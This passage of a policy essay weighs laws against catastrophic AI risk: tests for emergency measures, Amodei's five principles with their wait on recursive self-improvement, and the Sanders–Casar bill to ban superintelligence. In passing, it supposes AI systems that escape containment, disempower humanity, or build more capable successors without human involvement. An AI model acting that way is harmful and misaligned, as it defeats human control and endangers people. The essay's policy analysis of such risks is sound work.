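Suppose the official reads the full audit and agrees with the developer's warning that its next model could contribute to a catastrophe. She still doesn't know what anyone is allowed to do about it. The finding might support a month's delay, a permanent ban on such models, or a company secretly giving its rivals worse answers. People who fully agree about the danger can disagree about all of these responses.

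### Five tests for a measure

An error can be corrected only if it is visible, someone is able to act on it, and there is enough time to do so. Legislators can design a measure against existential risk so that its errors meet these conditions. Five tests help show whether they have.

1. Supporters state the evidence in advance, both what would trigger the measure and what would end it. Otherwise they can treat a quiet year as proof that it works and a bad year as proof that it should go further.
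2. The scope is narrow. If the measure restricts only the conduct that the evidence is about, a mistake does less damage before anyone finds it.
3. There is an expiry date, so somebody has to defend the measure again even if critics have found nothing wrong.
4. A body that can refuse reviews the measure. An adviser may spot an error but can't correct it.
5. There is a way to undo it. Officials can seal a confiscated model and give it back later, but they can't give back one they have deleted.

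A measure can fail one of these and still be worth having, but its supporters should be able to say why.

Some of the tests also work inside an institution. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project to build AI that matches human abilities. It recommends setting thresholds beyond which work must halt, letting technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency pause, and giving a board of experts binding authority.

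### Making emergency powers harder to renew

The best-developed proposal for limiting emergency powers comes from Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, who wrote *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) after the attacks of September 2001. He thought that after every major attack governments would demand extra powers, such as detaining people without the usual evidence, and he wanted to grant those powers only temporarily. The president could act alone for a week or two. Congress could then extend the emergency for two months by a simple majority, but the next extension would need 60% of the vote, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

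Few politicians vote against emergency measures just after an attack. Under Ackerman's rule, the government must persuade more of its opponents as the shock fades. Once 80% support is required, 21 of the 100 senators could end the emergency without first winning an election. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to hold most seats on the committees overseeing the emergency. That would have helped with the Atomic Energy Commission, whose overseers in Congress mostly shared its aims.

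Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless parliament extends it, and every extension after the first needs 60% of the vote. But in 2020 the government imposed its Covid measures under a disaster law that let a minister renew them each month without a vote, and they lasted two years. American officials similarly used export controls to take Fable 5 offline. Limiting one power therefore does little if officials can get the same result under another law.

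Expiry dates work badly when the person using the power can renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over the hostage crisis in Iran in 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than 40 years. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution.

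People who vote on renewing a power also need to know what they are renewing. The law behind the bulk collection of telephone records had an expiry date, but Congress extended it several times while the public knew nothing of the programme. The expiry date forced Congress to change the law only in 2015, after Snowden's leak had made the programme public.

### The case for deference

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, think courts and legislatures should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency. They argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that the executive has the most information, moves fastest and can keep secrets, while judges know little about the threat. Judges can panic too, and people may die if a court wrongly blocks a security measure. Posner and Vermeule also doubted that emergency powers inevitably accumulate, since Americans regained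 most of their freedoms after earlier wars. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they added that statutes like the National Emergencies Act barely restrain presidents, and that elections and public opinion are the main constraints.

Their point about speed is persuasive, and the history of the 1976 act supports their doubts about statutes. But the executive's better information helps a court only if officials share it honestly. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The government's lawyers withheld a naval intelligence report that undermined the claim. A federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983.

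Posner and Vermeule's argument also doesn't support deference to a company, because voters can't remove its chief executive. And it is less reassuring about the risk of extinction, because Americans got their freedoms back when a war was over, and this risk has no clear end.

They do accept that presidents sometimes need to prove their good faith, for example by appointing members of the other party. An AI regulator would have the same need if much of its evidence were secret.

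### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published five principles for American legislation on frontier AI. He rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The first principle would require developers to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The second would require tests by the government or testers it licenses. Officials could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk were unacceptable. They would have to follow a defined administrative process, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary. The third would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

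The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. This would give people time to study each model before it helped build the next. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. An agency could lengthen the wait, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work.

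Under the fifth, an agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without strong enough safeguards, even if it posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggests that the agency be the AI testing body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department.

Anthropic has adopted its own wait, but it lasts only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it, and that Amodei thinks even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

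The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found a 14-day wait so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six 90-day waits about a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because the previous model could keep working on AI research during each wait.

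Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI also criticised the legal proposal. Common Dreams reports that he told TechCrunch nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". He is right that a waiting period doesn't limit how much better each new model can be. The agency could limit this by using the blocking power in the fifth principle, but only if it set strict thresholds.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

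Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than Amodei, who wants to slow AI development down. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules and begun reviewing models. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

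After the pause, developers would need the department's permission to build or distribute advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected, modified or disabled, and that people who recklessly broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", the sponsors' term for what MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

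The sponsors have described superintelligence, the bill's central term, in two ways. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their later announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. One could argue that models on sale in 2026 met the first description, but it would be much harder to argue that they met the second. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

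### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which improved the chances of some federal AI law. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors wanted their bill to be a top priority if Democrats won. But the bill was still in committee after the election and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so they will have to reintroduce it. It would then normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and two-thirds of both houses if Trump vetoed it. In September he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". The ban therefore has little chance of becoming law before he leaves office in January 2029.

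The election was not clearly a vote for a ban, either. Landes reports that voters passed about 33 local ballot measures restricting data centres, out of roughly 45 on the subject, but were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

Amodei's principles are an outline, not yet a bill. They face the same veto, and Trump dismissed the first call for pacing by saying "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Compulsory outside evaluation may have the best chance, because Trump has already signed an accord that promises a voluntary version. States could also act first. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas.

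Anthropic has so far lobbied in the opposite direction. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said the company had supported exactly one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, this was an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei has since promised to make his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws, and he proposed testing this by writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

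### How the two proposals do

| Test | Amodei's principles | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence stated in advance | Partly | Partly for the pause, no for the ban |
| Narrow scope | Mostly | No |
| Expiry date | For each wait, but not for the law | No |
| Review by a body that can refuse | Yes for companies, unclear for the regulator | Yes for prison sentences, unclear for other orders |
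| A way to undo it | Mostly | For the pause, but not for the harshest penalties |

Under Amodei's thresholds, developers would know in advance what could get a model blocked. However, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that scientists can't reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so a regulator could approve dangerous work. The waiting period has a similar problem, because someone has to decide which models are "significantly more capable". METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, so people could easily disagree in good faith.

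The stated condition for ending the Sanders–Casar pause concerns the department's progress, not the danger. No finding would end the ban, and part of its definition is nearly impossible to apply, because the only conclusive test of whether a system can disempower humanity is to let it try.

The wait is suitably narrow because it restricts one use of a new model and leaves the developer free to sell it. The exception for safety work needs policing, though, since research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The sponsors' pause is much broader. A critic quoted by Hot Air puts today's frontier models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the bill's threshold of 10^25. He was attacking Anthropic, which he says had circulated draft legislation with the same threshold.

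Each of Amodei's waiting periods ends automatically, but the agency could lengthen them and the law would have no expiry date. Ackerman's rule suggests a remedy in which the agency could impose a 90-day wait on its own authority, but extending it would require a vote of Congress, with a larger majority each time. The sponsors' summary gives no end date for their pause. Federal agencies missed more than half of the deadlines Congress set them between 1995 and 2014, and they only began enforcing the REAL ID Act, a 2005 law on identity cards, in May 2025. A pause that depends on a department that does not exist yet could therefore last for years without anyone deciding that it should.

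Both proposals would give someone the power to refuse a developer. The Sanders–Casar bill would also require a jury conviction before anyone went to prison, which is a strong check, but its expert advisory board could only advise the department.

A developer could use its model fully as soon as Amodei's wait ended. It might not recover a lost lead, since he says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but a law that binds them all equally reduces that risk. Under the bill, the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and courts could dissolve its developer. If the department later found that it had misjudged the system, it could not restore the system or the company. Storing the model offline under guard would be easier to reverse, but someone might steal it, so destruction is defensible for a system that has shown it can escape.

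### When a ban could be permanent

Expiry dates and reviews may be dangerous if the threat is real. Suppose a ban comes up for renewal every year, and each time there is a 5% chance that legislators wrongly let it lapse. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Ackerman's rule would make a lapse more likely, because a fifth of the Senate could end the ban.

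He designed his rule for powers such as detention without trial. When those powers lapse, ordinary criminal law still applies and the police can still arrest terrorists. But if a ban on uncontrollable AI systems lapsed for a few months, a company could build one, and renewing the ban afterwards might achieve nothing.

A lasting prohibition can be justified when a single violation could do irreversible harm and the warning might come too late. It should restrict a specific act and give officials as little new discretion as possible, because a permanent ban on building something is less open to abuse than a permanent power to watch everyone who might build it. The bans on biological weapons have no expiry date for this reason, and the public gives up almost nothing under them. It might give up a great deal under a ban on superintelligence, if Amodei is right about what AI could do for medicine.

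Legislators can drop automatic expiry without giving up review. They could keep the ban in force until a majority votes to lift it, but require a vote every two years after an independent report on the evidence. They could also set out the conditions for lifting it. In October 2025 a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. Legislators who wrote that test into law would have to specify who measures the consensus.

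By these standards, the best candidate for a lasting ban is the practice of letting an AI system build a more capable successor with no human involvement. This ban would be narrower than the one Sanders and Casar propose. Amodei calls the practice "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", and Casar says his bill targets it. Inspectors could look for it in a developer's records of who approved each stage of training, without having to decide whether a model is smarter than people.

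Review can also be too slow to stop a danger already under way. A regulator could block a model first and defend the decision afterwards, as Ackerman would let a president do. But the hearing has to come before the block ends, and an order as short as the one against Fable 5 can end before a court rules. A useful statute might therefore let the regulator block a model for ten days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

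### Who overrules the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei has moved the problem of control from AI to its regulators instead of solving it. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei discusses at length how to control AI but never how to control the regulators, who could shut it down.

The objection is largely right, although Le Pogam exaggerates, since Amodei does ask for a defined process and wants to keep state laws and lawsuits. It applies even more strongly to the department Sanders and Casar propose, which would have wider powers. Both proposals also put the regulator under the president, who can dismiss the secretary of commerce or the head of any new department. If Congress somehow passed the Sanders–Casar bill in 2027, Trump would nominate the first secretary, who could end the pause by issuing weak rules that satisfy the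 bill's conditions.

American law is much better at correcting a regulator that blocks a safe model than one that approves a dangerous model. A blocked developer has money, lawyers and a reason to sue, and a court can overturn a decision that the agency can't justify. A developer that wins approval has no reason to sue, and outsiders usually can't force an agency to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to act against a possible violation.

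Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. This would help when a regulator approves a model too leniently, because an injured person could still argue in court that the developer had been careless. Lawsuits work for ordinary harms, but nobody can sue after an extinction, so somebody has to be able to challenge an approval before the model is in use.

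A statute could give that right to state attorneys general, who answer to different voters from the president. It would have to let them see the confidential test results and make the regulator wait a few weeks between approving a model and letting the developer use it. Congress could add a committee led by the opposition, as Ackerman suggested, with the power to call the regulator's scientists and publish their testimony. Officials who wanted to please the president or a developer would then know that people with no reason to favor either could see the same evidence.
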